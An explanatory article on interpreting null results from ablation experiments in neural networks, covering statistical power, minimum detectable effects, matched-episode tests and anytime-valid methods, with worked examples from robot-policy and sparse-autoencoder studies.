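# Interpreting null results when a model component is switched off: is the component unimportant, or was the test too small?

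## What it means to switch off a component and see no change

Ablation is a standard way to find out what a part of a neural network does. It is used in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. A researcher removes the part's contribution while the network runs, leaves everything else in place, and compares the network's behaviour with and without it. If behaviour gets worse, the part presumably mattered. Very often, though, behaviour barely changes, and it is less clear what the researcher has learned.

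An invented experiment shows why a null result is hard to interpret. A robot arm runs on a policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm puts a bowl on a plate in 9 of 10 attempts. A researcher thinks that one signal inside the policy tracks whether the gripper is holding the bowl. She switches the signal off, and the arm succeeds in 8 of 10 more attempts. She concludes that the signal doesn't matter for this task.

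She may be right, but her twenty attempts are little evidence either way, partly for statistical reasons and partly because of what "switching off" and "matter" mean.

### From a signal to a success rate

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions in this space. A feature is a direction that researchers take to stand for one property or function. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. A companion hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular.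 If so, features don't line up with single neurons, and researchers need a tool to find them.

That tool is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, and so on. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation of x:

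x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each d is the direction of one feature and b is a constant. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero on any given input. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on a typical token (a word or piece of a word). The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The dictionary therefore misses up to 35% of the variance, which ablating a feature cannot remove.

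*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) ablates a feature in a robot policy by setting the feature's strength to zero in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), running the decoder before and after the edit, and adding only the difference to the policy's own activations. The result is x minus f·d, where x is the original activation, f is the feature's strength and d is its decoder direction. This leaves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct unchanged. The precaution is worthwhile because replacing all the activations of the OpenVLA policy with the SAE's reconstruction, without ablating anything, reduced success from 68% to 35% at the best of four layers and to roughly zero at the other three.

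Zero is only one of the values that a researcher can put in place of the original. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) sets out the main options:

- Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. It is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value for most components, and it can push the network into states that never occur in normal running.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average over a set of inputs.
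- Resample ablation puts in the value that the component had on some other input.

Mean and resample ablation keep the network closer to its usual states than zero ablation does, but they remove only the information that varies between inputs. Mean-ablating a component that always supplies the same useful constant will therefore show no change. The two methods can also give different results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean ablation inserts one average activation, whereas resample ablation averages the effects of many separate replacements, and these differ in a nonlinear network. For an SAE feature, zero is a less arbitrary replacement than for most components, since the feature is already zero on most inputs.

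The researcher then lets the altered policy act. A rollout, or episode, is one complete attempt at a task, usually scored as a success or a failure, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed. All the rollouts for one component on one task under one condition make up a cell. Cells are small because rollouts take time: the robot or its simulator has to play out every movement. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), another study of robot policies, uses 30 rollouts per cell in one of its experiments, which is enough to detect a drastic effect. In one comparison, the policy succeeded in 28 of 30 rollouts when left unaltered and in 4 of 30 when the SAE processed an average over tokens. With an SAE that processed each token separately, it succeeded in 29 of 30, and a result this close to the baseline needs more careful interpretation.

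### Nine out of ten against eight out of ten

Researchers usually start by calculating a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the ablation changed nothing. By convention, they call a result significant when p is below 0.05. For 9 successes against 8, Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small counts, gives p = 1, the highest possible value. The difference is therefore not significant, but that does not show the ablation had no effect.

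Medical researchers have long mistaken a failure to detect an effect for evidence that there is none. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference that the researchers considered clinically worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. Similarly, only 5 of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack reached statistical significance on their own, but together the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

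A confidence interval guards against the error better than a p-value does because it gives the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For the bowl-moving robot, the 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from a gain of 24 percentage points to a loss of 42 (by Newcombe's method, treating the two sets of ten as independent samples). The signal could therefore be useless or slightly harmful, or removing it could eliminate almost half the policy's successes. The single best estimate is a loss of 10 points. With 30 rollouts the interval is narrower but still wide, running from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 18 for the cell with 28 and 29 successes.

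Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest true effect that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80%. Both can be estimated before running the experiment. Given 9 baseline successes in 10, Fisher's test would have given p below 0.05 only if the altered policy had succeeded 3 or fewer times in 10. If the baseline policy's true success rate is 90%, the MDE of this ten-against-ten design is about 68 percentage points. An ablation that halved the true success rate would most likely have gone undetected.

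*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends stating the minimum detectable effect (MDE) in the same sentence as any null result, meaning one where no effect could be distinguished from chance. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) tests, among other things, whether instructing AI agents to act strategically makes market prices more accurate. In the hardest setting, the median MDE was 0.36 against a baseline error of 0.69, so the null result there is informative. In an easier setting, the MDE was 0.38 and the baseline error was only 0.28, so even a treatment that removed the error completely could have gone undetected. The study makes no claim about that case.

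The researcher has to choose the threshold and variance used to calculate the minimum detectable effect (MDE) without looking at the result. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns against computing power from the observed effect, since that largely restates the p-value. The warning applies to part of *The Little Scientist* (2026), which compares versions of a language-model agent using ten runs of each. The study reports a useful MDE of 0.063 on its score. It also reports 26–40% power for the observed gaps of 0.01 to 0.04, which adds little beyond the fact that the gaps were small and the runs few.

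When an event never occurs in n trials, the rule of three can replace the interval calculation. It puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the event's true rate at about 3/n. This works because, if the event has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With zero events in 50 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. For ten trials, the rule gives 30%, slightly above the exact figure of 26%.

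*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, to predict whether an agent's next step needs a tool. On the model Gemma, removing the 100 most relevant SAE features changed none of the probe's 10 decisions. By the exact calculation, 10 decisions are too few to rule out a true flip rate of about a quarter. The removal did shift the probe's probabilities, by 0.058 on average, which counting flips missed. Removing random features had a negligible effect. Removing 200 of the relevant features increased the average shift to 0.146 and flipped one decision.

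### Four readings of a null

Suppose, then, that an ablation leaves the success rate apparently unchanged. Four quite different situations produce that result:

1. The policy does not use the component on these tasks.
2. The policy uses the component, but something else takes over when it is gone.
3. The test was too small to detect the effect.
4. The intervention did not remove what the researcher meant to remove, or the outcome measure does not register the change.

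Only non-use supports what the researcher with the robot arm wrote, and only for the tasks she tried. A signal for "the gripper is holding the bowl" might matter only when the bowl slips. If the bowl never slipped in her twenty attempts, she switched off a component that those attempts didn't need, and more attempts without a slip would not reveal its function. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, attaches the same condition to positive results: if removing a feature destroys a behaviour, the feature was necessary under the conditions tested, but another feature might compensate on other inputs.

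When other components can take over for the one removed, even a very large test can miss its importance. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, removed blocks from an image classifier and measured accuracy on 50,000 images. Removing a single block lowered accuracy by 0.11 to 0.34 points on average, depending on model size. Removing all blocks of one type at once lowered it by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the individual losses. Testing the blocks only one at a time would have made each seem nearly dispensable, even though the group was not. Removing several components together exposes this redundancy.

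A null result from a test that was too small reflects a limit of the experiment and leaves open how the network works. This is the only one of the four situations that more episodes of the same kind will fix. Kousar and Zia note that even with a large sample, a non-significant difference does not show equality. They set in advance the largest difference they would treat as negligible, then tested whether the effect fell within that margin.

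Failures of the intervention or the measure are harder to spot, because the experiment still runs normally and produces a result. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists assumptions behind such experiments: the ablation removes the full content of the concept, the intervention doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the behavioural measure reflects the property in question. None of the ten interpretability papers Lin and Liu audited had a section stating its assumptions, though they picked the ten by hand and make no claim about the wider literature. In the robot's case, the ablated direction might carry only part of the information about the grip, or the arm might now approach the bowl clumsily but still succeed, a change that a count of successes would miss.

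### Three senses of "important"

The word "matter" in the researcher's conclusion is also ambiguous. An ablation tests whether a component is necessary, meaning that the behaviour fails without it. A component can also be sufficient, meaning that adding it produces the behaviour, or it can carry information, meaning that an observer can read some property from it.

Removing any sizeable piece of a network does damage, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measure necessity against a control. They compare the accuracy lost when they ablate the components a task seems to rely on with the accuracy lost when they ablate a random set of the same size and kind. On a Boolean logic task, they identified largely the same components from one example to the next, yet removing those components reduced accuracy little more than removing random ones.

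Testing whether a component is sufficient for a behaviour requires the opposite experiment, activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not and checks whether the behaviour appears. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use two toy circuits to explain why the two experiments can give different results. If either A or B is enough to produce an output, removing A changes nothing because B still produces it, but copying A into a run that lacks both produces the output. If the output needs both A and B, removing A breaks it, but copying in A alone has no effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a more general result for a simplified model, showing that the strength of one effect does not bound the strength of the other without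 further assumptions. A researcher who relies only on ablation could therefore dismiss a component that patching would show to have a strong effect. However, forcing a feature on may bypass the computation that normally produces it, so a sufficiency test shows what the feature can do but leaves open what it does when the model runs normally.

Probes test whether a component carries information. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), another paper on causal claims, uses a model's refusal of harmful requests as its example. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the network could influence both the layer and the refusal. Similarly, seeing no change when a component is switched off doesn't show that the information is absent. The gripper signal,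 for example, could track the bowl perfectly without influencing the arm.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how often features that carry information are also necessary, using SAEs on the small Pythia language models. For each feature, the study found the next token most strongly associated with the feature's activity. It then subtracted the feature on fresh text and checked whether the model's predictions got worse for that token in particular. They did for 45% of the strongly associated features, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. Association is therefore evidence of function, but more than half of the strongly associated features still failed the ablation test. All four readings remain possible for each of those failures.

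## Robot memory ablations with fifty episodes per task

Ten attempts per condition were too few to show whether the invented robot's gripper signal mattered. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 50 episodes per cell in *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies*. Their system logs what it stores and reads, so they could often tell in advance whether removing a component should have an effect. When it should have none, any change in the results shows how much a cell of 50 episodes can vary by chance.

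SimpleARM adds a memory to a robot policy without retraining the policy. Many tasks depend on something the camera no longer shows, such as which container hides a cube or how many swings the arm has completed. SimpleARM writes these facts into small records during the episode. When the next step depends on the past, it reads the matching record and corrects the instruction it passes to the policy. On RoboMME, a benchmark of sixteen tasks, SimpleARM succeeded in 67.2% of episodes, compared with 44.5% for the strongest earlier method.

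The memory records are stored outside the network, so ablating one means running the system without it rather than subtracting a direction from the activations. Zhang and colleagues ran each of ten ablations on all sixteen tasks, with fifty episodes per task, for a total of 800 episodes per ablation. They matched each episode to one in which the full system attempted the same task from the same start. Seven of the ablations changed the memory and three changed other settings. Before adding up the results, they used the code and activity in the unaltered runs to list the tasks on which each ablation should matter.

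| What the ablation removed | Tasks that rely on it | Change on those tasks (points) | Average change on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route shown in a demonstration | PatternLock, RouteStick | −68.0 | −3.4 |
| Count of swings | SwingXtimes | −62.0 | −1.2 |
| Which container hides a cube, noted during the episode | ButtonUnmask, ButtonUnmaskSwap | −53.0 | +0.9 |
| Tracking of containers that move in a demonstration | VideoUnmaskSwap | −50.0 | +0.3 |
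| Objects singled out in a demonstration | VideoRepick, VideoPlaceButton, VideoPlaceOrder | −44.7 | −0.9 |
| Which container hides a cube, noted from a demonstration | VideoUnmask, VideoUnmaskSwap | −28.0 | −2.1 |

The seventh memory ablation used a model instead of a fixed rule to determine when to read the memory. This lowered performance by 17.2 points on the ten tasks with something to read and by 3.0 points on the rest.

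On the tasks that rely on the missing record, most of these losses are far too large to be chance. PatternLock lost 90 points without the route. Some of the nulls are informative too, because the logs give independent evidence that the system wasn't using what was removed. On VideoPlaceButton and VideoPlaceOrder, the system writes notes about containers in over 90% of episodes but never reads them, and removing the notes changed neither task's results. In a separate test, disabling two tools that track objects' identities lowered success by 49 points on tasks where the system reads the resulting records and raised it by 1.5 points where the tools run but nothing reads their output. Researchers who ablate a feature inside a network usually have no such log.

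### Sixteen points lost by chance

With the route record removed, the success rate also fell by 16 points, or 8 episodes in 50, on ButtonUnmaskSwap, where the robot has to find a cube after the containers have swapped places. The system never forms a route record on that task, so the ablation deleted nothing. A researcher who had tested only that task might well have concluded that the route record helps the robot find cubes.

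Zhang and colleagues also compared two sets of 2,400 episodes that should have been equivalent. In 11.9% of the pairs, one episode succeeded and the other failed, but the overall success rate differed by only 0.42 points. These flips mostly cancel over thousands of episodes, but less completely over 50. At that rate, a 50-episode cell has about six flips. If each is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the net change has a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4 episodes, which is 4.9 percentage points. Changes of up to ten points in either direction, about two standard deviations, are therefore ordinary.

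Sixteen points is still more than three standard deviations, but the 11.9% flip rate is an average over tasks. Tasks that almost always succeed or almost always fail have few flips, so ButtonUnmaskSwap, which succeeds about 60% of the time, probably has more than average. If 20% of its pairs flip, the standard deviation is 6.3 points, and a change of 16 or more in either direction should occur in one or two cells per hundred. The seven memory ablations include about 90 cells in which the component should not matter, so it is unsurprising that the largest change among them was 16 points.

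The study suggests comparing such cells with a noise band of −3.4 to +0.9 points. Those figures match the averages over all the unaffected tasks in the table above, and each average covers several hundred episodes. A cell of 50 episodes varies much more, so the band is too narrow for judging a single cell.

### The smallest loss a cell can detect

The power of a design follows from the same kind of arithmetic. Suppose that the full policy has a true success rate p₀, the ablated policy has a true rate p₁, and each runs n separate episodes, without matching. The difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of √([p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)]/n). A two-sided 5% test requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The MDE is therefore the value of p₀ − p₁ that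 satisfies

p₀ − p₁ = 2.80 × √([p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)]/n)

Since p₁ appears on both sides, solving the equation takes a few rounds of trial and error. The table gives the solutions for a baseline of 90%. It also gives the MDE for Fisher's exact test, using a standard correction to the approximation for all but the smallest design.

| Episodes per condition | MDE, normal approximation (points) | MDE, Fisher's exact test (points) |
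|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 68 |
| 20 | 36 | 45 |
| 50 | 22 | 25 |
| 200 | 10 | 11 |
| 800 | 5 | 5 |

The normal approximation is too optimistic for small cells, where one episode changes the success rate a lot. Fisher's test uses the counts directly. Given the total number of successes, it calculates how often chance would divide them between the two conditions at least as unevenly as observed. With three episodes per condition, the most extreme result is three successes against none. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six episodes succeed, and two of them put all the successes in one condition, so the smallest possible p is 2/20, or 0.10, and no outcome can reach the 5% level.

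In the invented ten-episode experiment, a fall from 9 successes to 3 is significant (p = 0.020), but a fall to 4 narrowly misses (p = 0.057). With 50 episodes, a fall from 45 successes to 36 is enough. This observed loss of 18 points is smaller than the MDE of 25 because a true loss of exactly 18 points would produce a smaller, nonsignificant observed loss about half the time.

The MDE also depends on the baseline. For 50 episodes, the normal approximation puts it at 27 points instead of 22 when the baseline is 60%, like that of ButtonUnmaskSwap. At very low baselines, the success rate has little room to fall. SimpleARM never succeeds at StopCube, so no ablation could have reduced its success there, however important the component. On the seed that Zhang and colleagues used for the ablations, it succeeded at InsertPeg in 3 of 50 episodes. Both tasks still count towards the small average changes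 on unaffected tasks. A continuous measure of the robot's movements might show a change where the success rate can't.

When researchers test many features, they need an even larger drop in success to show that any one of them matters. In 20 independent tests of features that do nothing, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that ablating features doesn't solve this problem when researchers evaluate thousands of them. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 20 features, each p-value has to fall below 0.0025, so in a ten-episode cell successes have to drop from 9 to 1. In a 50-episode cell, the MDE rises from 22 points to about 32. The correction reduces false claims that a feature matters, but it also produces more nulls, and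 each is weaker evidence that a feature is unimportant than an uncorrected null would be.

### Matched episodes

Starting positions range from easy to nearly impossible, so when two conditions use different episodes, one may get more of the hard ones by luck. Matching episodes by starting position removes that source of variation. McNemar's test uses the pairing by counting only the discordant pairs, in which one episode succeeds and the other fails. If the ablation has no effect, each discordant pair is as likely to be a gain as a loss. Five losses and no gains have a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, while six losses and no gains give 0.031. Significance at the 0.05 level therefore requires at least six discordant pairs, and six are enough only if they all go the same way.

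Given the per-task success rates that Zhang and colleagues report, about 29% of pairs would be discordant if the starting position had no influence on the outcome. The actual figure was 11.9%. Matching therefore helped detect small effects about as much as running 2.4 times as many episodes would have.

Even so, fifty episodes leave one of the more interesting results undecided. In 96% of VideoUnmask episodes, the system reads the record of where each cube is hidden, so the researchers expected removing it to matter. The loss was 8 points, or a net 4 episodes in 50. A net loss of four cannot be significant at the 5% level, however many individual episodes were gained and lost. Fifty pairs are too few to tell whether the robot has another way to find the cube or the true loss is larger, perhaps 15 points.

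The net change alone doesn't determine the p-value either. In a cell of 50 episodes, eight losses and no gains give a p-value of 0.008, whereas twelve losses and four gains give 0.077, although both are a fall of 16 points. Readers need the gains and losses for each cell to calculate the p-value, but Zhang and colleagues give these counts only as totals over all sixteen tasks.

### Pooling sixteen tasks

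Pooling the tasks gives 800 pairs per ablation. If 12% of pairs flip by chance and the ablation only adds losses, the MDE falls from a loss of about 23 points with 50 pairs to about 4 points with 800. Pooling is clearly the better test for a component that contributes a little to every task.

Most of SimpleARM's records matter on only one to three tasks. A loss on one task shrinks by a factor of sixteen when averaged with fifteen tasks that don't change, so the pooled test reliably detects it only if it is around 60 points or more. For example, removing the count of swings lowered the score by 62 points on SwingXtimes but by only 5.0 points in the pooled result.

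One of the pooled null results includes large drops on two tasks. In a robustness test, Zhang and colleagues made the system refine the coordinates for every kind of action. Overall success fell by 2.0 points, with 47 gains and 63 losses (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.15), but success on ButtonUnmask and ButtonUnmaskSwap fell by 20 and 22 points. The researchers attribute these drops to extra processing that delayed the button press the robot had to make before looking for the cube. The pooled result is correct for the average task, but it would be wrong to conclude that the change was harmless on every task.

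Searching sixteen cells for the largest loss raises the multiple-testing problem again. The researchers' advance list of expected effects helps, because a large loss on a listed task is much less likely to be a product of the search.

### When 800 episodes are worth fewer

The calculations so far assume that each episode, or each matched pair, is independent of the others. This is often false for episodes that share a task, a starting state or a trained network.

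SimpleARM on VideoPlaceButton is an extreme example. Zhang and colleagues ran the policy from the same 50 starting states with three random seeds, and it succeeded from the same 41 every time. The 150 rollouts therefore contain little more information than 50. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval for the success rate of 75% to 87%, while the 50 starting states alone give 69% to 90%. The zero spread between seeds shows only that the seed did not affect success, not that the success rate was measured precisely.

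It matters that pairs share a task when the researcher wants to generalize to other tasks. If the ablation's effects on pairs from the same task have a correlation of ρ, then N pairs in groups of m provide about as much information as N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent pairs. With 800 pairs in groups of 50, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective number to about 136. This reduction does not apply if the conclusion is only about these sixteen tasks.

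An entire run can also score lower for reasons unrelated to the ablation. Removing the route record coincided with a net loss of 24 episodes in 700 on the fourteen tasks that do not use it. The reported totals allow at most 48 losses and 24 gains on those tasks, for which McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.01. This may be chance, since it is the worst of seven such averages. But the ablated run may also have performed slightly worse throughout, for instance because of some difference between computing sessions. Such a shift would affect every cell in the run, so adding episodes to the same run would not average it out. Zhang and colleagues similarly attribute a 3.0-point loss in another setting to drift between sessions, even though its 63 losses and 39 gains give a p-value of about 0.02.

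Training adds another source of variation. Clémente, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *La-JEPA*, trained a small robot policy repeatedly, leaving out one component each time, and tested each version on 5,000 episodes per condition. Leaving out camera dropout, which randomly hides some of the cameras during training, raised success in cluttered, randomized scenes by 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 4.1. That interval covers only the variation between episodes for one trained network. Across three training seeds, the complete policy's success in those scenes had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the researchers treat the gain as unestablished.

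The same study tested whether a policy learns better when it also has to predict future camera features. The gains on three training seeds were 1.7, 1.4 and 3.3 points, each measured on 10,030 matched episodes, and each p-value was 0.002 or lower. The gain is hard to doubt for any one pair of networks, but if the three seeds count as three observations, a t-test gives p of about 0.07. More training runs would help here much more than more episodes. The same limit applies to switching off a feature in a finished network. The result concerns that network, and another training run might have put the function elsewhere.

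### Stating the MDE beside the null

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) handle many of these problems well in *Outcome Monitors*. They study language-model agents that call software tools, which sometimes return wrong data in a normal format, such as a negative price. Their monitor checks each result against rules learned from earlier runs. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor attaches a notice that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. On the ToolMaze benchmark, the notices raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

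All four models attempted the same 80 tasks, so the 320 matched pairs were not independent. Panthi and Abdelfattah used a sign-flip test, which combines each task's results across the models. It then randomly reverses the signs of these combined effects many times and checks how often the total is as large as the real one. Because the test treats each task as one observation, an easy or awkward task can't count as four.

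They then tested which elements of the notice helped by comparing versions with and without a specific diagnosis, changing when the warning arrived, and removing the list of alternative tools. Most comparisons used 114 pairs, from 57 tasks and two models. For each null result, they report the observed difference and a minimum detectable effect (MDE) from 10,000 simulated experiments at each effect size. Replacing a generic warning with a specific diagnosis changed completion by −2.6 points, with an MDE of 18, so the diagnosis might be useless or might be worth ten points. Changing the timing made a difference of 0.9 points, also with an MDE of 18. The MDEs for six null results range from 17 to 23 points, and they state that none of these results shows equivalence.

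Restoring the list of tools raised completion by 11.4 points (p = 0.028), although the minimum detectable effect (MDE) for a design of this size is about 18 points. A smaller effect can reach significance with some luck, so the MDE is not a threshold for observed results. The same luck tends to inflate the estimate. The 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 20.2 points, so the list may raise completion by much less than 11.4 points.

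Once the data are in, an interval can also be more informative than the MDE. In one control, Panthi and Abdelfattah ran the monitor on tasks with no faulty data, where a false alarm could only distract the agent. The agents completed 74 of 114 tasks both with and without the monitor. The MDE was 17 points, but the outcome differed in only ten pairs, five in each direction, and the 95% interval runs from −5.3 to +5.3 points. The interval is therefore evidence against a harm of ten points, which the MDE alone could not provide. In another null result, the agents completed 35 of 50 tasks in both conditions, but the outcome differed in 18 pairs and the interval is three times as wide, from −16 to +16 points.

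Calculating power from the observed effect would not have supplied this information because, as Jarmak warns, such a calculation largely restates the p-value. Let z be the observed effect divided by its standard error. In a two-sided test, the p-value depends only on z. So does the power calculated from the observed effect, which is approximately Φ(|z| − 1.96), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A p-value of 0.05 therefore always corresponds to an observed power of 50%, and a p-value of 0.15 to 30%. Any non-significant result will appear to have had low power, whatever the size of the experiment.

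Hoenig and Heisey made this objection in 2001. They also pointed out that, of two null results, the one with higher observed power has the lower p-value and so offers more evidence of an effect. A reader who trusts a null result more when observed power is high would wrongly take that result as the stronger evidence of no effect.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

Since rollouts are slow, a researcher may want to look at the results as they arrive and stop early. The tests described so far don't allow this. If she checks after every ten episodes and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, each check adds another chance of a false positive. If she continued indefinitely, she would eventually get a significant result even for a component that does nothing.

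Anytime-valid tests let researchers check results continuously as data arrive. Many of these tests use an e-value, which *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) defines as a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, the e-value has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, so a test that rejects the null hypothesis at 20 has a false positive rate of at most 5%. An e-process updates the value with each new observation and keeps this guarantee whenever the researcher decides to stop.

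A researcher can construct such a process by betting on matched episodes. She starts with one unit of imaginary money and puts half on "the ablation causes losses" and half on "it causes gains". Each discordant pair multiplies the winning half by 1.5 and the losing half by 0.5. If the ablation does nothing, these bets are fair and her money does not grow on average. If the ablation does harm, her money grows quickly. Nine losses in a row bring the total to 19.2 and ten bring it to 28.8, so she can stop at the tenth. McNemar's test at a fixed sample size needs only six, but it does not allow her to check after every pair.

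That tradeoff can be worthwhile when the effect is large. If an ablation turned half of all pairs from success to failure and none the other way, ten losses would take about 20 pairs, or 40 rollouts, compared with 100 rollouts for a fixed cell of 50 pairs. If the component does nothing, however, the total will probably never reach 20, and the researcher will use her whole budget and still need an interval to say how large an effect remains possible.

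*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides such intervals for ablation and patching experiments. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. The simplest version has a half-width of √(log(2/δₙ)/(2n)), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) and δ is 0.05, which spreads the 5% error probability over every possible stopping point. For a success rate, the half-width is 35 points after 50 episodes and 10 points after 800. The difference between matched episodes can run from −1 to +1, which doubles the half-width to 21 points at 800 pairs. An ordinary interval for 800 pairs, 12% of them discordant, has a half-width of 2.4 points, so the simple sequence needs far more episodes to show that an effect is close to zero.

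A betting version narrows the intervals when the scores vary little. Asiaee used both versions to check whether a 13-head circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small restores at least 90% of a behaviour. The simple sequence needed 1,875 samples and the betting version needed 102. In another comparison, the half-width fell from 0.067 to 0.016. These savings may be smaller for robots, because success-or-failure outcomes are noisier than the scores in the GPT-2 experiment. Each robot sample also takes more computation. A RoboMME episode can last 1,300 steps, which requires about 80 runs of the policy if it makes a new plan every 16 steps.

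Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* combines sequential testing with a correction for testing many features. The method builds an e-process for each feature from paired ablations, then uses the e-BH procedure to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among the selected features, to 5%. With K candidates, e-BH finds the largest k for which the k largest e-values are all at least K/(0.05k), and selects those k features. This is less strict than Bonferroni when many features have strong effects.

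On a GPT-2 task that requires working out which of two people receives an object, the method selected 6 of 89 features. The e-BH rule required each of the six to have an e-value of at least 297, compared with 20 for a single test. In the betting example, reaching 297 would take 16 losses in a row instead of ten. Model-X knockoffs, which compare each feature with an artificial decoy, found none on the same data. Five of the six features already had published interpretations that fit the task, which is some reassurance that the selections are real. The result doesn't establish whether the other 83 features matter. In Khera's synthetic tests, where the true effects were known, the method recovered features in proportion to the size of their effect, so some of the 83 may have effects too weak for it to detect.

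## Single features removed from robot policies

Without logs like SimpleARM's, a researcher who removes a feature inside a network often has only the success rate to judge the effect by. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports more than 15,000 such tests, each combining one concept, such as "bowl" or "open", with one task. Depending on the policy, removing the concept's feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of combinations. The researchers attribute these results to redundancy, meaning that several components carry the same information. But too few trials per combination to detect modest losses would also produce many "no effect" results.

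The project page for *Not All Features Are Created Equal* lists the results for all five policies. The table also gives each policy's normal success rate on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. "Total failure" means a drop of 100 percentage points.

| Policy | Normal success rate | Combinations with no effect | Combinations with total failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 67% | 28% | 6.3% |
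| GR00T N1.5 | 84% | 59% | 9.1% |
| π0.5 | 90% | 54% | 14% |
| X-VLA | 95% | 82% | 2.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95% | 92% | 0.5% |

### Choosing a feature for a concept

The researchers trained SAEs on each policy's activations, then looked for features that distinguish tasks involving a concept from tasks that don't. They scored each feature f as

score = d × freq

Here d is Cohen's d, the difference between the feature's average activation in the two groups of tasks, divided by the standard deviation. The second factor, freq, is the share of samples in which the feature is active. Frequency matters because these SAEs keep only the 64 strongest features at a time. A feature with a high average can still miss the top 64 on most samples, and removing it has no effect on those samples.

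A high score shows that a feature separates the tasks, but not that it represents the concept. In π0.5, the top feature for "interact" is active on one of the ten tasks in the LIBERO-10 suite and inactive on the other nine. Anything peculiar to that one task could produce the same pattern. If the feature tracks some incidental object, removing it and seeing no effect is little evidence about how the policy represents interaction.

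The ablation works as in Jin and colleagues' study, so removing a feature changes nothing on a task where it is never active. The researchers compared the effects of removing features on tasks that involve their concepts and tasks that don't. Some of the null results may therefore come from features that were already inactive, like SimpleARM's deletion of a route record that never existed. Those results would show that the policy doesn't use the feature on that task, and a backup wouldn't be needed to explain them.

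The paper sets no threshold for "zero effect". It sorts the results into zero effect, partial effect and total failure, so zero effect presumably means that the success rate was the same with and without the feature. How often the two rates match depends heavily on the number of episodes. The first version of the paper specifies five episodes per task for each condition. A revised version gives 20 to 50 for the main results and five for the earliest sweeps, but no figure for the ablation cells, so five is the most likely number there.

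### Small average losses in X-VLA

The X-VLA results cover 2,480 combinations across LIBERO's four suites of ten tasks each. The last column below divides the mean change by the share of combinations that changed at all.

| Suite | Combinations with no effect | Mean change (points) | Mean change where there was one (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 82.6% | −2.2 | −13 |
| Object | 98.2% | −1.3 | −72 |
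| Spatial | 85.2% | −2.6 | −18 |
| LIBERO-10 | 74.7% | −2.4 | −9 |

On the Object suite, the few combinations that changed mostly had large drops in success rate. On LIBERO-10, the combinations that changed averaged −9 points. If both conditions have five episodes, the smallest possible change is 20 points, so a fair number of ablations must have raised the success rate. Removing a useful feature should rarely help, so most of those gains are probably due to chance, which would have produced some of the losses too.

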